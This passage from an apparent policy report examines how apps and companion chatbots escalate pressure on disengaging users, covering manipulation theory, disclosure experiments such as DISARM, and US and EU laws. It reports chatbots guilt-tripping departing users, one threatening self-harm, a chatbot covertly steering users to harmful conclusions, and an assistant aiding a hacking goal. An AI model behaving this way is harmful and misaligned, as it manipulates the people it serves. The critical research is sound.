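The figures are invented, and the real ones would probably rise more slowly, since exams alone may cause a learner to ignore four reminders in a row. If a reminder went to a spam folder, the lack of a response is not evidence about the learner. Still, silence is a reason to send a first reminder, and perhaps a second through another channel in case the first never arrived. It is a weaker reason for each later one, so reminders should become less frequent, not more, as the silence lengthens.

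Forgetfulness also justifies only some kinds of intensity. Someone who has forgotten to do a lesson needs a message she will notice, but telling her that the mascot is heartbroken doesn't help her remember.

### Friends and advertisers

People often admire a friend who won't take no for an answer, and a friend who rings for the third time may be the only person to notice that something is wrong. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. The opposite vice is holding back when one should speak up, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. On this view, a system that never presses anyone isn't necessarily well behaved.

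But the comparison between a friend and an app is poor. A friend can ask what's wrong and change course after hearing the answer. Each call also takes time and risks some goodwill, so most friends limit how often they call. An app's tenth reminder costs almost nothing to send, and the app seldom collects the reason the user hasn't responded.

Friends aren't always a good standard either. Noggle observes in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulation makes up a large share of everyday wrongdoing, particularly between people who are close. If so, guilt-tripping isn't acceptable just because friends do it to each other.

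Advertisers routinely press strangers, and some philosophers argue that advertising seldom manipulates anyone. But a poster doesn't change when a passer-by looks away, so it isn't an example of escalation. Online advertisements that follow a shopper who abandoned a basket are closer to an escalation policy, and the argument about refusal applies to them too.

### Chips, salad and two selves

A more serious argument for pressing is that people don't always do what they want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform with the host of a party. If a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips, the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

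Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities describe a visit to a feed:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self into one more.

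The reflective self is satisfied after 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user then stays for another p/(1 − p) items on impulse, gaining nothing and losing W each time. This gives

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this and decides whether to visit at all. If the expected net benefit is negative, the user stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the feed more tempting has these effects:

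| Temptation, p | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A company that tracks only the middle column will think its product is improving until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they show that it can happen even to a platform that aims only to make users happy. The company can't detect the problem from session length alone, because visits also get longer when the content gets better.

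The model supports the case against escalation. Impulse affects how long a visit lasts, but the reflective self decides whether to visit, so a week's absence is better evidence of what someone wants than a long session. A provider that pulls the user back therefore overrules the self that was thinking clearly. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that content embedded on other sites can draw people in before the reflective self can refuse, and a notification with a tempting preview arguably does the same.

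The same idea also supports the case for pressing harder. People put off French lessons, exercise and tax returns because the effort comes now and the benefit later. In the model, impulse only keeps people on a platform, but it could plausibly keep them away too. A learner's silence could then come from the impulsive self, and a nudge would help the reflective self.

So inconsistent preferences don't settle whether to press. A provider has to find out which self withdrew, and it can't do that by checking whether pressure worked, since either self may give in to pressure. It could ask people at a calm moment how much they want to use the product, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. They also suggest inserting breaks, because if many people leave as soon as a feed suggests a pause, impulse was probably keeping them there. Finally, they suggest tracking how many people visit as well as how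 long they stay, since long sessions with falling visitor numbers are a warning. An escalation policy makes this evidence unreliable, because it brings visitor numbers back up without making the product better for its users.

### Tying oneself to the mast

A user can also decide in advance which of their conflicting wishes should take priority. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus sets an escalation policy for himself. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to add more rope if he begs for release. In a modern psychiatric version, a patient who is well signs a statement asking for treatment during a future episode of illness, even if they refuse it at the time.

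Odysseus's arrangement had features that a notification policy often lacks. He chose the goal, and he knew that his crew would do nothing worse than add rope and that the restraint would end once the ship had passed the island. He therefore consented to a ceiling and a stop rule as well as to the pressure.

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* describes a much milder self-binding tool, an assistant called INA. The user types a goal, such as studying, and answers up to two clarifying questions. Every two seconds, a language model uses the screen to score how far the user has strayed from that goal. If the user seems distracted for four seconds, INA sends a polite message offering to restart the task, then repeats the nudge every 30 seconds until the user returns or presses Stop.

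INA's pressure doesn't escalate, since the interval between nudges is fixed and the designers asked for gentle wording. INA also responds when people leave their own task, whereas most of the systems in this report respond when people leave the product. But ten minutes of shopping during a study session would still bring about 20 nudges.

In a three-week field study, 22 people used INA for one week, a simpler reminder app for another and a logging app for a third. A language model estimated that they were off task 10.4% of the time with INA and 16.6% with the reminder app. It used the same kind of score that triggers the nudges, so the participants' own ratings are a useful check. Participants rated how well their activity matched their goal at 4.44 out of 5 with INA and 4.23 with the reminder app, a smaller difference in the same direction.

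Even so, nine of the 22 complained in interviews that INA disrupted their work or added to their load, although they had volunteered, had set the goal themselves and were mostly getting what they wanted. Evidently, people can agree to a goal without agreeing to how hard an assistant pushes them toward it. The researchers had deliberately kept their description of the apps brief, so participants probably didn't know about the 30-second interval when they started. In earlier interviews, some people had asked to control how often and how persistently such an assistant would intervene, but the researchers left that for future work.

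Users can consent to an assistant's strongest pressure only if they know how hard it may eventually press them. Neither tapping "Allow notifications" on the first day nor setting a goal of one lesson a day authorises a pleading message on day ten.

A harder question is whether users should be able to withdraw consent partway through. INA's Stop button works at any time, so users can easily escape the tool when they are tempted. Odysseus had himself tied up so that he couldn't escape. But software that holds people to an earlier wish may be enforcing one they have sensibly given up. For most apps, a mistaken stop loses the user a lesson or an hour's work, so stopping should take effect at once. Someone who wants a stronger tool could choose a short delay in advance, say ten minutes, after which a repeated request to stop is final.

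Authorisation doesn't make every goal worth supporting either. When the stated goal was to hack into a hospital server, INA praised progress towards it and treated an ethics lesson as a distraction.

### Is open pressure still manipulation?

Philosophers usually treat manipulation as at least presumptively wrong, though pressure can also be wrong without being manipulative. They disagree about what manipulation is, and whether telling users about an escalation policy is enough depends partly on the definition.

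Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. If they are right, disclosing an escalation policy makes it much less manipulative, because a user who knows that the reminders become sadder in tone after three days of silence, and why, can weigh that fact like any other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some standard examples of manipulation are out in the open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on. Other accounts try to cover such cases. Noggle's 1996 account holds that people manipulate others by trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant ideals, for example by making them feel undeserved guilt. His broader "Mistake Account", proposed in 2025, also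 includes pressure that gets people to act against their own better judgment.

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | Does disclosing the policy cure it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | The target is unaware of it | Yes, if users take the information in |
| Trickery | It produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion | Only if the false belief or undeserved guilt goes away |
| Pressure | It makes refusing costly, short of coercion | No, because the cost remains |
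| Mistake Account | It produces a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's better judgment | Only if the mistake no longer happens |

A companion app might tell a user that it will be lonely if she goes to bed. If it has no feelings, her guilt is misplaced, and a notice in the settings may not prevent that guilt. A user who knows about the tactic and still stays up until two, against her own judgment, has made the second kind of mistake. But someone might answer a nagging app because one tap is less trouble than six more reminders. That choice is sensible, so the Mistake Account has difficulty explaining why the nagging is manipulative, while the pressure account explains it easily.

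Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that an open guilt trip either leaves the target no real choice, which makes it coercion, or leaves her free to give in for a bad reason. Neither is manipulation, they would say, though either may be wrong. In practice the two sides are closer than their definitions suggest, because both can hold that disclosing a policy makes it less deceptive without making it acceptable.

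When a policy is learned, it is also possible that nobody intended the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps those that raise engagement can manipulate without intending to. One answer draws on Michael Klenk, who defines manipulation by a lack of concern for whether an influence reveals good reasons to the target. A bandit algorithm that keeps a mournful reminder only because it got users to take lessons fits that description well. Another answer is that the fault lies with designers who took too little care over what their system might learn.

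*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and his co-authors, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. Critics of escalation policies therefore can't show that a policy reduces users' autonomy just by showing that it manipulates them.

Even manipulation can sometimes be justified on balance. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Many people would accept this but still think an honest method would have been better. The example does little to justify a companion app that pleads with departing users, since the friend is helping someone to leave.

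### Could the company defend it in public?

Another test, publicity, doesn't require a definition of manipulation. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that principles of justice should be ones people could accept while knowing that everyone else knew them too. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein turned this condition into a practical rule that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. They thought the rule was a good guide for private organisations as well.

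To apply the test to escalation, a company imagines explaining its rule to the people who receive the messages. It could easily tell them that it sends two reminders and then stops, but it would struggle to say that it makes them feel guiltier each time they ignore a message because this brings some of them back.

Asking whether a company could defend its escalation policy in public is a useful test only if the company has to defend the specifics, including what triggers escalation, what steps follow and where it stops. Nearly any company could defend "we send helpful reminders to inactive users", but that could also describe a much less defensible policy. The test is also hypothetical, so a company can pass it without disclosing anything. Users may still have a right to know about a policy that the company could defend, if only so that they can turn it off.

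A shameless company may also be willing to defend almost anything, and users may accept terms that are bad for them. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is acceptable, though failing it is much stronger evidence that something is wrong.

### Four cases

Ana, who ignored her French app for 14 days, once wanted to learn French and may still want to. That justifies a reminder or two, but nothing in this case justifies making her feel guilty. After that, the app could ask her plainly whether she wants more reminders, and treat no answer as a no. Stopping too early does her little harm, because she can reopen the app whenever she likes. If she had asked it to nag her until her exam in June, daily reminders until then would be fine, though she would still need a way to cancel them.

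Delaying a dose of medication can do real damage, depending on the drug, and the patient has usually asked for the reminders. An assistant may reasonably move from a chime to a phone call, and then to contacting a relative the patient has named, if the patient agreed to those steps. But a missing entry in the app doesn't always mean the patient forgot. She may have taken the pill without logging it, or stopped because of side effects. The assistant should therefore use the phone call to ask why there is no entry. If she says she has decided to stop, the alarms should end, and she needs to talk to a doctor or pharmacist.

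An assistant's tone has no reason to sharpen at any point. In an early philosophical account of manipulation, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. They counted this as manipulation even though the drug was medically necessary. An app that expresses disappointment at a missed dose puts the same kind of pressure on its user.

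When a user says goodbye to a companion app, their wish to leave is clear, nothing urgent is at stake, and they have normally set no goal that staying would serve. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The best defence of pressing them to stay is that they chose a fiction. Philosophers generally accept that a play may work on its audience's emotions, and a user who asks for a clingy vampire can't complain when the character is reluctant to let them go.

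That defence covers a line or two in character, but not notifications the next morning, which reach the user outside the story, or a threat of self-harm like the one Chen and Hiniker documented. Theatre audiences can also walk out, so a user's second goodbye should end the scene, even if the character would want it to continue.

The strongest case for pressing harder is a user who leaves during a suicidal crisis, since the harm may be irreversible and a crisis can distort judgment for a few hours. Baron's example of the drunk guest is a fair comparison. If a user has just described a plan to die and the assistant replies "Goodnight!", it has failed by holding back.

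An assistant that presses harder should do so to keep the user safe, which is different from keeping them in the chat. Leaving may even be a good sign if the user is going to wake a partner or call a crisis line. The assistant can repeat an offer of help, ask directly whether the person is safe right now, and make it as easy as possible to reach a human. It shouldn't say that the user's leaving will hurt it, or make them feel guilty for going. Those tactics put the chatbot's supposed needs ahead of those of a person in danger, and could add to that person's feeling of being a burden.

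The limit on escalation is hardest to set when a user is in crisis. If the assistant may alert a relative or the emergency services without permission, some people will want to know that before they confide in it, and some of them will say nothing once they do. Keeping the policy secret might save a life, but once the first users discover it, many others may trust the assistant less. Asking people in advance whom to contact avoids part of the dilemma, but many users in a crisis will never have seen the question.

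## Does telling users about the policy protect them?

A company can disclose its escalation policy for two purposes. One is to weaken the pressure, since a learner who knows that every silent user gets the same heartbroken message on day eight may feel less guilty about ignoring it. The other is to give people information they can act on. Before installing a language app, a learner could compare its message limit with a rival's. If an app that promised at most three messages a day sends a fourth, she can complain, and cite the promise as evidence if she wants a refund.

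Disclosure can make it possible for users to complain even if it does nothing to reduce the guilt they feel. Nearly all the experiments measure only whether disclosure weakens the influence, so their mostly disappointing results don't settle whether companies should disclose the policy.

### Warning people about a default

Most of the evidence concerns defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form that records which treatments someone would want if they were dying and too ill to say. (The paper reports both 758 and 1,027 participants.) The researchers randomly gave each participant a form with boxes already ticked either for prolonging life or for comfort. Some participants learned this before they started and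 others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with no boxes ticked.

| When participants learned about the default | Chose comfort, comfort ticked | Chose comfort, prolonging life ticked | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After this choice | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Before this choice | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| After a first choice, then chose again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

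The percentages are averages over five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still influenced choices after the warning. But the gap was also about two fifths smaller with the warning, which may mean it gave some protection. Both interpretations are uncertain because, among people who were warned, the default had a statistically significant effect on only one of the five treatments and on the average. Participants also learned from the warning that others had the opposite boxes ticked, which removed any hint that the default was a recommendation, and few companies would write a notice like that.

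When the form asked about the overall goal of care, more than 75% chose comfort regardless of which box the researchers had already ticked, so people who knew what they wanted didn't need the warning.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that disclosing a default did not protect people from its influence. In one of their seven experiments, they offered free hot chocolate to about 200 people at a university. With a sign explaining the default and its purpose, 90% took whipped cream when it came automatically and 2% when they had to ask for it. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. In another experiment, online workers could add or drop paid surveys. They completed an average of 9.6 when the full set was the default and 7.0 when it wasn't, with or without a disclosure. Pooling four of the experiments, the researchers estimated the default's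 effect at 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A 2018 paper led by Hendrik Bruns reported three laboratory experiments on environmental choices in Germany and the Netherlands. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* classifies the results, along with those from Loewenstein's and Steffel's teams, as mainly null.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 117 effects from 23 publications, found that open nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That result is fragile, because two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared among studies that included a group with no nudge. An earlier version of the paper, *‘Fear of the Light’?* (2023), covered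 19 studies and found no difference. Disclosure probably does little to strengthen or weaken a default.

This result suits a government that wants to nudge people openly, since it can disclose a nudge without weakening it, but it also means users can't count on disclosure to protect them. The result provides little evidence about companion apps or apps that guilt users into returning, because 88% of the effects come from defaults and only two come from field settings.

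### Why knowing may not help

Steffel and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing between wanting to resist a default's influence and being able to. People treat the default as a starting point and think first of reasons to keep it. They can learn this from a notice without learning how to think about the choice differently.

Their later experiments support this explanation. Participants imagined renting an apartment with 14 possible upgrades. With only a disclosure, they ended up with 4.4 more upgrades when these were included by default than when they had to add them. The gap fell to 2.4 when they also wrote down why they might prefer the standard or upgraded version of each item. Making people spend at least a minute on the decision didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from considering the alternative rather than from slowing down.

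Disclosure might weaken emotional pressure more than it weakens a default. A message saying that a mascot is heartbroken relies partly on the feeling that someone has been let down. A notice that software sends every user the same sentence on day eight undermines that feeling, whereas a ticked box involves no similar mistake to correct. In one of the apartment experiments, participants who learned which upgrades the landlord wanted them to take chose fewer of the ones that mainly benefited him (4.9 instead of 6.1), although the default's effect did not shrink. People can evidently push back once they know what someone wants from them. Consistent with this, De Freitas later found that people respond less to a curiosity hook if they perceive manipulative intent.

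But feelings can outlast the beliefs behind them. The woman whose companion threatened suicide knew it wasn't a person and was frightened anyway. Disclosure can even backfire. Earlier research on conflicts of interest found that it sometimes left people feeling more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Disclosure also doesn't change the other dimensions of intensity, such as how often a phone buzzes or how many pages a cancellation process has.

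No published experiment seems to have compared users who are told that an app's reminders will become sadder with users who get the same reminders without being told. The closest experiment studied chatbots that give advice.

### Labels on a manipulative chatbot

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that labels manipulation during a conversation. They had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer people towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda.

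About half the participants used the chatbot with DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appeared in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest reply. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted and the tactic and hidden motive explained, and a summary in the corner showed a running count.

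Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without labels and 3.3 points with labels, a reduction of 78%. With labels, their intention to act on the advice fell from 4.2 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale, and their trust that the chatbot had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5.

Disclosure worked much better here than it did with defaults. One likely reason is that people can see from a label which sentence to doubt, and most people know how to doubt an argument. Some participants may also have given the answer that seemed expected after the warning. The researchers tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary only together, so they can't tell which of them produced the effect.

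The evidence on what people noticed comes mainly from interviews with 12 people who tried an earlier version. They liked the tags, which they could read without doing anything. One had sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". They mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic and example so far, and some found it overwhelming, so Smith and colleagues replaced it with the short summary. This suggests that few users will read a complete list of what a system does while they are busy with something else, although such a list is useful to an auditor.

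In the main experiment, 40.5% of the messages from people with DISARM showed no resistance, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. The 40.5% figure probably overstates how passive people were after the warning labels appeared, because it covers whole conversations of about eight messages, and roughly the first three came before them. Still, many people changed their minds less without ever arguing back.

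Two features of the study limit what it can show about escalation. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so it can't show whether labels help anyone leave. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could reassure people that it is safe to stay. The labels also came from the chatbot, which had to choose a tactic and a hidden motive before writing each reply. When the researchers asked a language model to identify tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly agreed with those of human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. If a companion chatbot learned to plead during training, its provider wouldn't have a written plan like this to take labels from.

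### Eighty-three clicks

A user who understands a policy still needs to be able to act on it. In *Available but Not Usable*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted how many clicks an expert needs to configure every notification setting in four apps. They then asked 11 teenagers, aged 14 to 17, to each try tasks on two apps they used regularly, including setting notifications the way they wanted.

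| App | Clicks to configure everything | Screens | Teenagers' average clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 83 | 22 | 4.6 |
| TikTok | 40 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Snapchat | 27 | 6 | 5.7 |
| YouTube | 16 | 3 | 4.0 |

The averages come from only three to six teenagers per app. They also don't measure failure, since the teenagers could stop wherever they liked and some may have been happy with most of their notifications. One left Instagram's settings alone out of habit. Another used a temporary pause for school, which took few steps but would run out after a few hours. The count also leaves out the phone's own settings, where a user can silence a whole app at once.

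Still, the teenagers did about the same amount of work on every app, although Instagram required five times as many clicks as YouTube. People seem to have a small, fairly fixed amount of patience for settings menus. If a company's disclosure tells users they can change all this in the settings, its usefulness depends on how much they can change in about five clicks.

Information helped in some cases. One teenager learned during the session that they could download the data an app held, and thought this was a good function. But when Dong and colleagues asked the teenagers to delete an Instagram account, they averaged almost 20 clicks, compared with 13 for the expert, and several got lost, even though they knew exactly what they wanted to do and that it was possible.

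### What a useful disclosure would contain

The disclosure should say what triggers the escalation, what steps follow, how far it can go and when it stops, in words that a user could check against her own phone. It could be very short for Ana's language app, which followed a schedule that contacted her more and more often during her 14 days of silence.

| Part of the policy | What the app could tell Ana |
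| --- | --- |
| Trigger | If you go three days without a lesson, we send more reminders. |
| Steps | You get two a day from day 4 and three a day from day 8, one of them by email. |
| Ceiling | We never send more than three a day, and the wording stays the same. |
| Stop rule | There isn't one. Reminders continue until you switch them off. |

A company that had to publish the last line would probably add a stop rule before publishing it, and that rule would protect even users who never read the notice.

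The ceiling needs to cover every dimension of intensity. The clearest way to disclose tone is to show users the strongest message. Ana learns almost nothing from "Our reminders may become more expressive," but if the app shows her the line in which the mascot accuses her of giving up on him, she can decide whether she wants to receive it. A companion app could show its most insistent reply to a goodbye. A notice that the companion is artificial doesn't disclose how it will behave when users leave.

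The timing of disclosure also matters. Ana should see the ceiling and stop rule when the app asks for permission to send notifications, because that is when she decides whether to allow them. The app should remind her of both when it first increases the pressure, and the company should ask her permission again before raising the ceiling. A companion app should tell users the policy before their first conversation, because an emotional goodbye is a bad time to read about it.

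A company could disclose its escalation policy in a general notice, next to the message pressuring the user, or in a setting the user controls.

| Form | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General notice | People can compare apps and hold the company to its word | Most users won't read it, and those who do may have forgotten it by day eight |
| Notice at the moment of pressure | It reaches people while the pressure is acting on them | People may stop noticing it |
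| Setting the user controls | It reduces the pressure itself | It depends on the starting value and the effort of changing it |

The evidence favours the setting, if it takes only one or two taps and starts at a low level. DISARM gives some support for notices shown at the moment of pressure. A general notice is the least likely of the three to make anyone feel less guilty, but it is the most useful for complaints, because journalists, regulators and other users can read the same promise.

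All three can work together without much text. Suppose a reminder ends with "3 of 4" and a button marked "Stop". Ana can see where she is in the sequence and when it will end, and she can end it with one tap. If a fifth reminder arrives, she has proof that the app exceeded its stated limit. Duolingo told a user that its reminders didn't seem to be working but not that the emails would resume three days later, so the user had no such check.

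The wording has to stay plain, or the notice becomes another reproach, like Duolingo's promise to stop bothering a user.

### Objections to disclosure

People stop noticing warnings that they see too often, and Smith and colleagues kept only one compulsory notice partly for that reason. But an escalation notice doesn't have to accompany every message. Ana's rising-frequency schedule increases the intensity twice in 14 days, so she would see two notices among 32 reminders. A company that needed many notices could reduce the number by escalating less often.

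Users might also game a published policy. If a company discloses that its app offers half price after ten days of inactivity, some subscribers will go inactive to get the discount. This costs the company money but hardly harms users, and the company can disclose that an offer may follow inactivity without stating the amount or the exact day.

Companies can also game disclosure, which is a more serious problem. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis examines a US rule under which bank customers don't get overdraft coverage on their current accounts unless they choose it. She finds that firms can systematically undermine the mechanisms that keep people on the protective default, and that the people who leave the default may be those who most need it. An app with a low starting limit could likewise keep asking users to raise it, or offer them in-app currency for doing so. Those requests should therefore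 count toward the message limit, and the app should not keep asking after a user refuses.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the ceiling. A competitor can discover Ana's whole schedule by opening an account and ignoring it for two weeks. Users don't need to know the valuable secrets, which are the data, the prediction model and the weights that engineers give to different goals. Twitter's and Duolingo's engineers have published far more about their algorithms than a disclosure would require. Secrecy is a better reason for withholding the exact trigger, which might reveal how a company predicts that someone is about to cancel.

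More worryingly, companies may treat disclosure as permission to steer users harder. In another of the apartment experiments by Steffel and colleagues, a landlord told tenants, either before or after they chose, how the default would influence them. Tenants who were told beforehand rated him more ethical (5.0 versus 4.4 out of 7) and were more willing to deal with him again (4.7 versus 4.0). They were somewhat more willing even when he admitted that he wanted a tax break. Yet the default influenced their choices just as much. The Conversation's *Default choices have big impact* concludes that openness may earn a company loyalty without making its defaults less effective.

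A company could gain trust by announcing a policy that still works against its users, then answer any complaint by saying it had warned them. The publicity test has the same weakness, so companies should have to limit the pressure they put on users as well as disclose it.

### Promising a ceiling for a policy nobody can describe

The last objection is that a provider can't disclose a learned policy because it doesn't know what it is. This is partly true of the escalation steps. A model that uses hundreds of inputs may not follow a rule as simple as "two a day after three days", and its behaviour can change each time engineers retrain it.

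The ceiling is different because the provider can enforce it from outside the model. Suppose the model proposes five notifications for a silent user today and the promised maximum is two. Separate, ordinary code can count what the user has already received and block the other three, without anyone having to understand why the model proposed five. The same code can count unanswered messages and close the channel after the fourth. Douyin's hard-coded gap between pushes already works this way, although it is far too short to protect users from getting too many notifications in one evening.

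Such limits are easy to enforce for anything software can count, including messages, channels, discounts and the number of screens between a user and the cancel button. Limits on tone are harder to enforce. If the model chooses from a pool of written reminders, staff can read them all and delete any that exceed the limit. If it writes its own sentences, the provider needs a way to recognise a guilt trip, and the failed classifier in the DISARM project suggests that this would be unreliable.

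A provider can avoid part of that problem by taking the decision away from the model at the most important moments. After a user's second goodbye, for example, a companion app could replace the model's reply with a fixed "Good night" and send no notifications until the user comes back. The app would still have to detect the goodbye, but that is easier than judging the tone of every possible reply. It would also need an exception for users who seem to be in danger.

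Below the ceiling, the provider can report what the model did even if it can't explain why. It might publish how many messages the model sent last month to people who had been silent for a week, including how many went to the most heavily contacted 1%. The average could be low even if a few users got 30 messages a day.

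## What does the law already forbid or cap?

The law seldom requires a provider to set and publish a ceiling on escalation, though a provider can do so voluntarily. Existing rules ban particular tactics, limit how often or when a company may contact someone, or require it to disclose certain information. Two new American bans come closest to addressing the problem, because they apply to what a chatbot does after a user tries to leave.

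### Guilt at the exit

Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on March 24, 2026 (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. For minors, the law requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against eight "manipulative engagement techniques". One is simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user indicates that they want to end a conversation, cut usage time or delete the account. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) quotes this clause from the enacted law, and the wording matches the version the House passed (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, 2026).

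The clause in effect bans one kind of emotional pressure after a user clearly signals that they want to disengage. The ban covers even the first reply, so the pressure doesn't have to rise over several messages to count. But the operator only has to take reasonable measures to prevent it, so one lapse by a chatbot doesn't necessarily break the law.

Washington's list also covers conduct before and after the goodbye, including prompting a minor to return for companionship, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them. The first of these would apply to a companion's notification the next morning, even if it were cheerful.

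Oregon enacted SB 1546 a week later. Its exit clause names the same three signals and adds any other attempt "to arouse guilt or sympathy". California's SB 243, the earliest of the three laws, has no such clause. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies not to assume that complying with SB 243 means they comply with the other two.

| | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 | California SB 243 |
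| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
| Simulated distress when a minor tries to leave | Reasonable measures against it | The same, plus other appeals to guilt or sympathy | No rule |
| Whom the operator must treat as a minor | Users it knows are minors, and all users of a chatbot directed to minors | Users it knows or has reason to believe are minors | Users it knows are minors |
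| Which chatbots | Human-like ones that can sustain a relationship | Only those that also remember the user, raise emotional topics unprompted and keep up a personal dialogue | Human-like ones that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| Private lawsuits | Through the state's consumer protection act | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Same as Oregon |

The definitions matter for general assistants. Gluck thinks the Washington and California wording may capture multipurpose tools, while Oregon's is narrower.

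Neither exit clause covers every tactic that De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit of companion apps. Both clearly cover emotional neglect, where the companion acts hurt, which kept people for the shortest time in the experiments. They least clearly cover the curiosity hook, which kept people longest, because a chatbot that has one more thing to say isn't simulating distress. Washington separately restricts statements designed to discourage breaks, and a court might treat the hook as one, but Oregon's list has no equivalent.

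The larger gap is that neither exit clause covers adults. Chen and Hiniker's participants were adults during their relationships with chatbots, so the clauses would not have protected them, even the woman whose chatbot companion threatened suicide.

### Are the terms too vague to follow?

Gluck points out that Washington's restriction on discouraging breaks could cover a wide range of engagement patterns, which makes it hard for companies to tell what it prohibits. Washington's law also doesn't define "directed to minors" or authorise an agency to write clarifying rules. Oregon's limits on what a companion may express to a minor could also raise First Amendment problems.

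The objection is strongest against Washington's item on "excessive praise", since nobody can say how many compliments are too many. The exit clauses are more precise because they specify both the moment and the emotions, but they still leave some hard cases. "I'll miss you, sleep well" expresses a little loneliness without trying to detain anyone, and a cautious lawyer might delete it. An operator can avoid the doubt by giving minors a plain farewell, and they lose very little by it. The words "reasonable measures" also help honest companies, since an operator that had tested its chatbot with a few hundred goodbyes and corrected the bad replies would have evidence to show a court.

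### Broader bans in Europe and China

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, protects adults too. Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. It then lists three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines:

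- giving some options more prominence than others;
- repeatedly asking for a choice that the user has already made, especially through intrusive pop-ups;
- making it harder to end a service than to sign up.

The second practice is pressuring users after they show signs of disengaging, but it appears as an example for possible guidelines, so a regulator still has to show that a given pop-up meets the general test. It also fits a feed that asks every week whether a user would like to switch notifications back on better than it fits a fifth reminder to a silent learner, because only the feed is asking again for a choice the user has already made.

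Two gaps in Article 25 matter more. The article applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A platform in this sense stores its users' content and distributes it to the public. TikTok qualifies, but a language app that only sends lessons and reminders does not, nor does a private chat with a companion.

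An EU consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, email or other remote media, with an exception for enforcing a contract. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban can cover advertisements shown in an email inbox if they are frequent and regular enough and the person hasn't consented. But the ban sets no numerical limit, and a company could argue that a reminder to do a free lesson isn't a solicitation.

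Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to chatbots and notification models alike, but its threshold is high. To show a breach of its ban on manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
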